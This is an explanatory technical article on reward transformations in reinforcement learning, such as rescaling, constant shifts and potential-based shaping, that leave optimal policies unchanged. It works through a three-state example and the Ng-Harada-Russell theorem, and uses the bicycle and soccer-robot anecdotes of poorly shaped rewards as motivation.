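# Reward transformations that leave optimal policies unchanged

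## When do two reward functions count as equivalent?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns how to act from numerical rewards. A designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the agent can take, and the agent searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Different reward functions can have the same best behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which behaviour is best. A reward transformation is a rule that turns one reward function into another. Researchers have identified which transformations leave the best behaviour unchanged in a single known environment, and which do so in every environment.

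### Decision processes, policies and values

The agent's situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite in most of the results that follow. The transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on anything earlier in the agent's history. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function R gives the number R(s, a, s′) that the agent receives for moving from s to s′ by action a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

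Some authors let the reward depend only on s, or only on s and a. Letting it depend only on s is a restriction, because such a reward cannot make one action better than another if both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Letting it depend on s and a loses no generality for a fixed T, because averaging R(s, a, s′) over the next states gives such a reward and leaves every expected return unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all three arguments because the averaged reward matches the original only relative to that T.

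A policy, written π, gives each action a probability in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, an endless sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Most trajectories depend partly on chance, so we compare policies by their expected return, J(π). Sorting all policies, including randomised ones, by J gives the ranking of policies.

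Three functions describe a policy state by state. The value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the gain or loss from choosing a once in place of whatever the policy prescribes. Q and V satisfy the Bellman equation,

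Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where E stands for the average over next states s′, weighted by T. V⋆ and Q⋆ denote the same functions for the best possible behaviour.

An action is optimal in a state if it has the highest Q⋆ there, and a policy is optimal if it gives positive probability only to optimal actions. Every optimal policy maximises J, but Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can maximise J and still prescribe a suboptimal action in some state that the agent never reaches.

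A policy's occupancy measure gives the discounted expected number of times the policy makes each transition (s, a, s′). The policy's expected return is the inner product of its occupancy measure and the reward function, which is the sum over all transitions of this number times the transition's reward.

### A three-state example

An agent starts in state A and ends in state C, going either directly or through state B. The discount factor is 0.9.

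| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | direct | C | 1 | 1 |
| A | detour | B | 1 | 0 |
| A | gamble | B | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | gamble | C | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | move on | C | 1 | 2 |
| C | stay | C | 1 | 0 |

C is a terminal state. The last row follows the convention in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), where a terminal state always transitions to itself with zero reward. This lets a model with infinite trajectories represent a process that stops.

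One can compute the values backwards. V(C) is 0. From B the agent has only one move, so V(B) = 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. At A the three actions come out as follows:

- direct: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- detour: 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- gamble: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.9

Detour is the optimal action, V⋆(A) is 1.8, and the optimal advantages are −0.8 for direct, 0 for detour and −0.9 for the gamble. The occupancy measure gives the same V⋆(A). Under the detour policy, the agent steps from A to B once and from B to C a discounted 0.9 times, so the value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Later sections reuse this example.

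### Why behaviour does not pin down a reward

An observer who knows the transitions and the discount factor, and assumes the agent acts optimally, learns very little about the rewards from watching it go from A to B to C. With the other rewards as in the table, the detour is optimal for any direct-route reward up to 1.8, even −1,000,000. If the direct-route reward is instead fixed at 1, the detour is optimal for any reward at B of at least 10/9, about 1.11. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

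Even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not identify its reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch pointed out in 2021. The problem goes back to the start of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell's founding paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), calls it degeneracy and proposes choosing among the candidates with a heuristic that favours rewards separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Later work often keeps the whole set of candidates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the "feasible reward set" as all rewards for which the demonstrator's occupancy measure is optimal, and removes the freedom of scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

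A construction in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how loose this equivalence is. For any deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal, whatever the transitions are. Such a reward contains no information about why anyone would want that behaviour.

### Same optimum or same ranking, in one environment or in all

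Applying that construction to the detour policy gives a second reward function for the three-state example, the ±1 reward. The reward is +1 for detour, −1 for direct and the gamble, and +1 for the single action at B, while the terminal state C stays at 0. At A, detour is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, direct −1, and the gamble −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55. Detour is still the only optimal action, so the two reward functions have the same optimal policies. However, the gamble is now better than direct, which reverses their order under the original reward.

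Two rewards are optimum-equivalent, for a given T and γ, if they have the same set of optimal policies. They are order-equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate treat these as separate relations and note that order-equivalence implies optimum-equivalence but not the reverse, as the ±1 reward above illustrates. If the agent can reach every state, two rewards that rank policies the same way for one starting distribution do so for every starting distribution.

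The ranking includes policies that randomise, so it contains more than the order of the three actions. Under the original reward, an agent that tosses a fair coin at A to choose between the detour and the gamble has an expected return of 1.35, which beats the direct route. If the reward for the direct route rises from 1 to 1.5, the order of the pure choices is still detour, direct, gamble, but the coin-tossing policy now ranks below the direct route. To be order-equivalent, two rewards must agree on all such mixtures, and so on the relative sizes of the gaps between actions as well as their order.

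Someone who can compute an exact optimal policy only needs a transformation to preserve the optimal policies. But as Skalse and colleagues observe, reinforcement learning algorithms often come with no guarantee of finding the global optimum, and it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, since the agent could end up with any policy in it. People face a similar choice when they state goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a task given as a set of acceptable policies from a task given as an ordering over policies.

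The other choice concerns the environment. If the detour action stops leading to B and instead takes the agent straight from A to C, the agent earns nothing for it under the original reward but still earns +1 under the ±1 reward.

| Action at A | Original reward | ±1 reward | Original reward, detour leads to C | ±1 reward, detour leads to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| detour | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |
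| gamble | 0.9 | −0.55 | 0.9 | −0.55 |

An agent trained on the ±1 reward keeps choosing the detour, which is now the worst of the three under the original reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the same failure with a learned reward that ranks the user's favourite state first but swaps the second and third. The agent behaves perfectly while the favourite is within reach, but once it isn't, the agent heads for the state the user likes least.

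One definition counts two reward functions as equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies under every transition function T and every starting distribution, with the states, actions and discount factor γ held fixed. These three are fixed because someone learning a reward from data typically knows them exactly, but knows T only through interaction with the environment. Fewer reward transformations meet this definition than preserve optimal policies in a single environment, since each added environment can rule out transformations but never admit new ones.

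### The kinds of change

Skalse and Abate define five kinds of transformation, and most of the theory uses these or combinations of them.

| Transformation | What it does to the reward | What one must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rescaling | Multiplies the whole reward function by one constant greater than zero | Nothing |
| Constant shift | Adds the same number to the reward of every transition | Nothing |
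| Potential shaping | Adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state (the potential) | γ |
| Redistribution over successor states | Changes the rewards of the possible next states of a state-action pair and keeps their expected value | T |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | Changes the reward in any way that keeps the set of optimal actions in every state | T and γ |

### Who works on the question

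An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may learn slowly, but a designer who adds rewards along the way risks changing which policies are optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to add rewards without this risk. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) recasts the 1999 result in terms of gradients and conservative fields.

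These transformations are a problem for those who infer rewards from behaviour, because they cannot detect any transformation that leaves behaviour unchanged. Imperfect demonstrators help somewhat. If a demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes those that lose more reward less often, then the frequencies of its actions at A give information about the sizes of the gaps between 1.8, 1 and 0.9, which a perfect demonstrator would hide. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer still cannot detect potential shaping or redistribution under one standard model of such behaviour, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q⋆. How much this matters again depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate remark that the wrong reward is tolerable for someone who merely wants to imitate the demonstrator, but not for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about. Econometricians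 who estimate preferences from sequences of choices have long had the same difficulty, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits its basic non-identification lemma to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

Decision theorists approach rewards through preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) lists among this approach's advantages that it can reliably compare suboptimal policies, which requires more than knowing which policies are optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) applies the axioms to whole histories of an agent's experience, but the resulting utility may depend on the entire history. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest step requires a further axiom.

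## Why does potential shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged?

### Bonuses that agents learned to collect

Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way, and early attempts sometimes went wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

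*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts another case, a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of these well-known "bugs" to bonuses that lack the form of potential shaping, in which a potential Φ gives the agent an extra

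F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The agent gives up the potential of the state it leaves and gains the discounted potential of the state it enters, so a move away from a high-potential state costs something.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, shows the difference with a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions to a goal. Rewards are not discounted. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back then gains 1 each time, so the rider gets more reward by doing this forever than by finishing. Suppose the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. A step forward from one position to the next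 still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back gives −2 in total, as it did without a bonus, and every route from the first position to the goal gets the same total bonus of 9.

The same problem appears in recent work. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, gave agents in small grid worlds a bonus for progress with no penalty for retreat. They calculate that an agent moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells collects about 0.118 per round trip of six actions, including turns. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 2.0 if repeated forever, whereas reaching the goal gives a reward of less than 1. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with a bonus of this kind. This result alone does not establish that the agents were looping, but it is consistent with the calculation.

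### The sum that collapses

The proof that potential shaping avoids this problem needs only addition. Take any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards of its first T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on entering s₁ and loses γ × Φ(s₁) on leaving it, so the two terms cancel. The same happens at s₂, at s₃ and at every other state along the way. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only the two ends survive:

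γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term, leaving −Φ(s₀). Over an infinite trajectory, shaping therefore only subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return.

This last step requires a γ below 1 and a bounded potential. Every potential is bounded when there are finitely many states, but with infinitely many it may not be. Jenner and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts at 0 on the line of whole numbers and can only move away from 0, to the right or to the left. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the added reward is 1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left. This addition equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) if Φ is 0 at 0 and on the left, about 1.11 at position 1, about 2.35 at position 2, and keeps growing further out. But it changes what is optimal, since going right now earns an extra 10 in total and going left earns nothing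 extra. The potential grows as fast as γᵀ shrinks, so the end term does not shrink to 0.

The agent does not choose its starting state. If J is a policy's expected return under the original reward and J′ its expected return under the shaped one, then

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where the average runs over the starting distribution. The subtracted number is the same for every policy. The difference in expected return between any two policies therefore stays what it was, and so does the whole ranking, including the policies that randomise.

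The argument does not use the transition function, because the cancellation happens on each trajectory separately, regardless of its probability. A designer who knows only γ and the set of states can therefore add any bounded potential difference, and the original and shaped rewards will be order-equivalent in every environment with those states and that γ. The cancellation also does not depend on how the agent picks its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only a small area around themselves, whereas the original theorem covers policies that see the full state.

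### What happens to V, Q and the advantage

Equal differences in J do not settle which actions are optimal in states that a policy never reaches. For that one needs the result state by state, and the same sum gives it. Start the trajectory in an arbitrary state s and follow any policy. The return changes by −Φ(s), so

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

For Q, put the shaped reward and the new V into the Bellman equation:

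Q′(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))]

The two terms in γΦ(s′) cancel, which leaves Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Both functions fall by the same amount, and the amount depends on the state but not on the action. The advantage is the difference between them, so it does not change at all:

Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In each state, potential shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions by the same amount. The differences between them don't change, so the best action stays the best.

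Klassen presents a proof that works directly on the optimal values. Start from the Bellman equation for Q⋆, in which the agent takes the best action a′ at the next state, and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q⋆(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so we can move it inside the maximum. This gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q⋆ − Φ in place of the unknown function. When γ < 1, that equation has exactly one solution, so Q⋆ − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem.

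Klassen remarks that potential shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because the identities for V and Q hold for every policy, not just the optimal one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum before shaping still falls 0.1 short afterwards. Shaping preserves these differences but not ratios. For example, a potential of −100 at the starting state turns expected returns of 1.8 and 1 into 101.8 and 101, which makes the worse policy look almost as good in percentage terms.

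### A large penalty that changes nothing

In the three-state example, suppose a designer gives the middle state B a potential of −10 and leaves A and C at 0. Moving from A to B now pays 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 instead of 0. Moving from B to C pays 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 instead of 2. The direct route still pays 1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would avoid B at all costs, but the values at A come out as before:

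- direct: 1
- detour: −9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8
- gamble: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.9 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.9

The agent loses 9 on entering B and gets back 12 − 2 = 10 on leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. The gamble leads to B only half the time, so the expected loss and the expected amount regained are both halved. V(B) rises by 10, from 2 to 12, as the formula predicts, and V(A) doesn't change because the potential of A is 0.

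### Why looping never pays

Without discounting, a loop earns no net shaping reward, which is a common explanation of the bicycle result. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that when a loop is split into a path from s to s′ and a path back, the potential difference adds to one path what it subtracts from the other. The claim is false with discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that single steps of a loop may well carry positive shaping rewards, and that the theorem supports only the weaker statement that no policy can raise its return by looping.

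A loop of L steps that starts and ends in s₀ has a discounted shaping total of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), as Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive. If Φ(s₀) is negative, this total is positive, even when the agent just stays in place. For instance, if the three-state example also had a "wait" action that kept the agent in B with an original reward of 0, then with Φ(B) = −10, each wait would give a shaped reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

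Under the shaped reward, an agent that waits in B forever collects 1 per step, which is worth 10 in total after discounting. Leaving at once is worth 12, so the agent has no incentive to loop as the bicycle agent did. Under the original reward, waiting forever is worth 0 and leaving at once is worth 2, so the gap is 2 either way. Waiting once and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 under the shaped reward and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the original, 0.2 less than leaving at once in both cases.

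From B, the agent will receive a discounted shaping total of 10 whatever it does. If it leaves, it gets the 10 at once. If it waits, it gets 1 now and still has 10 to come one step later, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Waiting spreads the same total over more steps and delays the real reward of 2 for going to C. A bonus that rewards progress without penalizing retreat has no such fixed total, so each lap adds to what the agent receives.

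### Constant shifts and positive rescaling

The waiting bonus also explains why one can add the same number c to every reward. Give every state the same potential k. Then each step adds γk − k = (γ − 1)k, whichever states it connects. To add c per step, choose

Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) for every s,

a formula that Gleave and colleagues use to show that a constant shift needs no separate treatment. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1 the potential is −10 everywhere, and every value rises by 10, which is what a reward of 1 on every step for ever is worth. In the three-state example the direct route goes to 11, the detour to 11.8 and the gamble to 10.9.

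These figures assume that the agent keeps receiving 1 per step while it stays in C. The equivalence holds when the process never ends. If the process stops at C, or C keeps its reward of 0, a constant shift favours longer or shorter routes and can change the optimal policy. The formula also fails at γ = 1, where it would divide by zero. In that case, as Gleave and colleagues note, a constant shift makes the values of an endless process diverge, and a constant added to the potential has no effect on the rewards.

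Positive rescaling leaves the optimal policy unchanged for a simpler reason. Multiplying every reward by λ also multiplies every return and every advantage by λ. If λ is positive, the order of the policies stays the same. If λ is zero, all policies tie, and if it is negative, their order reverses.

Gleave and colleagues combine the two operations in one definition. Two bounded rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if

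R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some λ above 0 and some bounded Φ. They prove that this is an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense, so that rewards fall into separate classes. To go back from R₂ to R₁, divide by λ and use the potential −Φ/λ. Two such changes in a row, with λ₁ and Φ₁ and then λ₂ and Φ₂, amount to a single change with the factor λ₁λ₂ and the potential λ₂Φ₁ + Φ₂. All the members of a class have the same optimal policies in every environment, as long as the states, the actions and γ stay fixed.

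### The optimal values as a potential

Among all the possible potentials one is special. If the designer sets Φ equal to V⋆, the rule V′ = V − Φ makes the optimal value 0 in every state. The expected shaped reward of an action becomes

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′)] − V⋆(s) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s),

which is its optimal advantage. In the three-state example V⋆ is 1.8 at A, 2 at B and 0 at C. The table compares the reward of each transition under the original reward and under the two potentials.

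| Transition | Original reward | Φ(B) = −10, others 0 | Φ = V⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct, A to C | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| detour, A to B | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| gamble, lands in B | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| gamble, lands in C | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| move on, B to C | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| stay, C to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Φ = V⋆, the shaped reward is −0.8 for direct, 0 for the detour, and either 0 or −1.8 with equal probability for the gamble, which averages −0.9. These expected rewards are the optimal advantages from the original problem. The agent can act optimally in every state without planning, by taking the action with the highest expected immediate reward, because the shaped reward already accounts for future rewards. A single sample of each action may not be enough, because an agent that tried the gamble once and landed in B would see a reward of 0, the same as for the detour.

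A designer who knows V⋆ has already solved the problem, so in practice designers have to guess at it. Klassen describes a grid world from the 1999 paper in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent that heads for the goal makes roughly 0.8 units of progress per step. A natural guess at a cell's value is therefore −d/0.8, where d is the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal. For a cell eight moves away, this gives −10.

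Another version has four flags that the agent must pick up in order before it goes to the goal. For an agent that has collected n flags, the guess is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With two flags, the guess is −t/2.

Such guesses can be crude without changing the optimal policy, because the theorem holds for every bounded Φ. How well Φ estimates V⋆ affects only the speed of learning.

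### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues explain the cancellation by analogy with physics. The potential is like a height assigned to each state. In ordinary calculus on a network of points, the gradient of a height function assigns to each link the height at its end minus the height at its start. Potential shaping has the same form, except that the height at the end is multiplied by γ, and Jenner and colleagues define it as a discounted gradient. The return of a trajectory then corresponds to a line integral, which physicists use to calculate the work a force does along a path.

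Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, much as the work done against gravity between two places doesn't depend on the route. The gradient of a bounded potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is conservative because its discounted sum telescopes. They also prove the converse, that every conservative reward is the gradient of a potential. If all trajectories from s have the same return, call that return G(s). It equals one reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so G(s) = R(s, a, s′) + γG(s′). Setting Φ = −G gives R(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Whether adding a non-conservative reward can also leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment is a separate and harder question.

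The analogy also shows what shaping cannot change. In physics a conservative force has zero curl, meaning roughly that it does no net work around a tiny loop. The discounted version of curl is the difference in return between two trajectories of two steps each, with the same start and end states. In the three-state example the agent can go from A to B to C, or from A to C and then stay in C. Under the original reward the difference is (0 + 0.9 × 2) − (1 + 0) = 0.8. With Φ(B) = −10 it is (−9 + 0.9 × 12) − (1 + 0) = 0.8, and with Φ = V⋆ it is (0 + 0) − (−0.8 + 0) = 0.8. Each potential contributes zero to the difference, so shaping does not change the part of the reward that ranks the detour above the direct route.

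Two trajectories between the same two states generally collect the same total shaping only if they have the same length, because the end term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on when the agent arrives as well as where. Ordinary physics has no such requirement, since a difference in potential there depends only on the endpoints.

Jenner and colleagues also liken shaping to a gauge transformation in mechanics. Physicists describe a moving system with a function called the Lagrangian, whose integral along a path, the action, determines which path the system takes. Adding certain terms to the Lagrangian changes the action only by a constant, so the motion stays the same. The Lagrangian corresponds to the reward, the action to the return, and the added term to potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues use this correspondence to rederive the time-varying potentials that other researchers had found earlier. They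 call the analogy "far from perfect", because physics has continuous time and classical mechanics involves no chance, whereas a decision process moves in steps and its agent maximises an average.

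## Is potential shaping the only change that is safe in every environment?

In the 1999 paper that introduced potential shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any other kind of added reward, there is some environment and original reward function for which the policies that are optimal with the addition are not optimal without it.

### The theorem

Fix the states, the actions and γ, and let the agent have at least two actions. A designer chooses an added reward F(s, a, s′) without knowing the transition function T or the base reward R, which is the reward function that F will be added to. The theorem has two halves:

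- If some potential Φ satisfies F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for all transitions, then R and R + F have the same optimal policies, for every T and every R.
- If no such Φ exists, then there is some T and some R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) restate both halves in an appendix to *Robusta*, a paper on choosing input features for machine learning. In the second half, they claim that the shaped and original problems have no optimal policies in common, so an agent that solves the shaped problem perfectly is certain to behave suboptimally in the original one.

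The theorem also covers γ = 1, under conditions Klassen lists. Every policy must eventually reach the same terminal state, and F does not have to fit the formula there.

*Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, traces the first half of the result to work by Porteus in 1975 and treats the 1999 paper as a rediscovery that added the converse.

### A bonus that works until something changes

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 to the three-state example only when the agent moves from A to B. This bonus is not a potential difference, because it adds 1 to the total for the route through B but not to the total for the direct route.

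The bonus doesn't change the optimal policy in this example because the detour was already the best action. The table shows the values at A when one thing about the example changes.

| Version of the example | Direct, no bonus | Detour, no bonus | Direct, with bonus | Detour, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Direct route pays 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Detour reaches B only half the time, and otherwise C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 |
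| B has a second action that leads back to A and pays 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 5.26 |

The second version changes only the base reward, and the bonus makes the agent take the detour even though the direct route is better. The third version changes only the transition probabilities, and the bonus has the same effect.

In the last version, the detour is still the best action at A, but the bonus changes the best action at B. Without the bonus, moving on to C is worth 2 and going back to A is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. With the bonus, the agent can go back and forth between A and B forever and collect the bonus of 1 on every second step. This loop is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, from A and about 4.74 from B. So the agent never reaches C and earns none of the original reward, like the bicycle that rode in circles.

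The agent chooses a worse policy only if the extra bonus makes up for the lost original reward, so it can never lose more than the largest difference in total bonus between two policies. In the second version, that difference is 1 and the agent loses 0.5. Loops make this limit much looser because the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly.

The designer can fix the bonus by giving B a potential of 1/0.9, about 1.11, and the other states a potential of 0. Moving from A to B still adds 1 to the reward, but leaving B subtracts 1.11 and staying in B subtracts 0.11 per step. With those two penalties, the bonus is safe in all four versions.

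### Why every other bonus fails somewhere

A short reconstruction of the proof uses one choice of base reward and two small environments.

If the base reward is −F/2, adding a shaping reward F changes it to F/2. An optimal policy for the original problem minimizes the expected total of F, while an optimal policy for the shaped problem maximizes it. If two policies have different expected totals of F, no policy can do both. So F can be safe for every base reward only if, in every environment, it gives all policies the same expected total.

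This condition first implies that F cannot depend on the action. For any states s and s′ and any two actions, we can build an environment in which both actions lead from s to s′ with certainty. Whatever happens after s′ is the same in both cases, so the totals can differ only in the value of F on the first step. The two values must therefore be equal, so F depends only on s and s′, and we can write it as F(s, s′).

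The second environment has two routes. Pick any state as a reference and call it C. For each state s, let G(s) be the total of F that the agent collects if it jumps straight from s to C and stays there forever:

G(s) = F(s, C) + γF(C, C) + γ²F(C, C) + …

Now build an environment in which one action leads from s directly to C and another leads from s to s′. From s′ every action leads to C, and the agent never leaves C. The direct route collects G(s), and the route through s′ collects F(s, s′) + γG(s′). These must be equal, so

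F(s, s′) = G(s) − γG(s′).

Substituting Φ = −G gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Since s and s′ were arbitrary, F is a potential difference. If some of the three states coincide, a route becomes a loop, and the same comparison works with the loop repeated forever.

For the bonus of 1 from A to B, G is 0 in every state because no jump to C earns a bonus. The formula then requires F(A, B) to be 0, but it is 1. This difference of 1 is the extra bonus the detour earns over the direct route, so the bonus changes the optimal policy under any base reward where the direct route beats the detour by less than 1. In the earlier example, the direct route won by only 0.5, with 2.3 against 1.8.

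Both routes in this environment, s to s′ to C and s to C to C, are two steps long if we count the agent's first step in C. Jenner and colleagues define their discounted curl from pairs of routes like these. They prove that a reward with zero curl must be conservative if any two moves out of the same state can be continued to a common next state. This condition always holds when every move is possible, so comparing two-step routes is enough to detect any unsafe F.

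### Environments the designer can rule out

The environments in this proof can be unrealistic. The second one requires a jump from any state straight to C, which a designer working on a grid world knows is impossible. *Reward Shaping* calls the 1999 result a "partial converse" because the result assumes that every transition might be possible. A designer who knows that some transitions are impossible might hope for more freedom.

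Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge of the environment often gives the designer no extra freedom to change the reward. They represent the designer's knowledge as a list of allowed transitions. The true environment may lack some of these transitions, but it has no others. In a grid world, the list might contain all moves between neighbouring cells, while the designer might not know where the walls are or how often the agent slips.

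The theorem then needs only a condition called distinguishing actions. If the agent can move from s to s′ and from s to s″, there must be one action that may lead to s′ and a different action that may lead to s″. Under this condition, an added reward is safe for every base reward and every environment that fits the list if and only if it is the difference of a bounded potential on the allowed transitions.

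For finitely many states, the −F/2 argument explains why. As before, F cannot depend on the action. One choice of allowed move in each state gives the largest possible total of F from every starting state, and another choice gives the smallest. Because the actions are distinguishing, a single environment can offer both moves in every state. If F is safe, the largest and smallest totals must be equal, so all allowed paths from a given state have the same total. F is then conservative, and every conservative reward is a potential difference.

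Without the distinguishing-actions condition, bonuses other than potential shaping can be safe. Suppose the gamble were the only action at A, with unknown odds of landing in B or C. A bonus of 5 for landing in B is not a potential difference, because the path from A to C through B collects 5 and the direct path collects nothing. But the bonus cannot affect any decision, since the agent has no choice at A and never returns there. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough to rule out such bonuses.

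If the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly, many reward additions besides potential differences are safe, even when they must leave the optimal policies unchanged for every base reward.

### Why the bonus must suit every base reward

The theorem also assumes that the designer doesn't know the base reward, a condition that is easier to overlook. Doubling a reward function never changes the optimal policies, but it is the same as adding F = R, which is usually not a potential difference. In the three-state example, this F totals 1.8 along the detour and 1 along the direct route, while a potential difference would have the same total along both.

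This does not contradict the theorem, because the added reward F was tailored to R. Adding the same F to a different base reward can change the optimal policy. If the base reward is 0.4 for the direct route and 0 for everything else, the direct route is best. Adding F makes the direct route worth 1.4 and the detour 1.8, so the agent switches to the detour and earns nothing under the base reward.

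The course notes *Inverse RL* state the theorem with both conditions, for all transition functions and all base rewards. But they also say that multiplying the reward by a constant is a special case of the theorem. This is a mistake, because the amount that rescaling adds depends on R, while the theorem concerns a single F that has to work for every R.

Wang and colleagues use a tailored bonus to train an agent that selects features for a classifier one at a time. The agent receives a single reward at the end, which is higher when the classifier makes fewer errors on clean and slightly corrupted data. They add a bonus at each step equal to the improvement in that measure. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to the final reward, so they double every return and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

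Each step's bonus has the form of a potential difference, but the agent keeps the potential of the last state when the episode ends, so the total bonus differs between policies. The bonus is safe because it rewards the same thing as the base reward. If the final reward instead favored selecting as few features as possible, the same bonus could lead the agent to select more.

### Shortened versions of the theorem

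Papers that use potential shaping often cite the theorem in a line and tend to omit its conditions. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) describes the potential form as "necessary and sufficient" for guaranteeing consistency with the optimal policy. Its statement of the theorem mentions neither the transition function nor the base reward, so readers need to know already what the guarantee covers.

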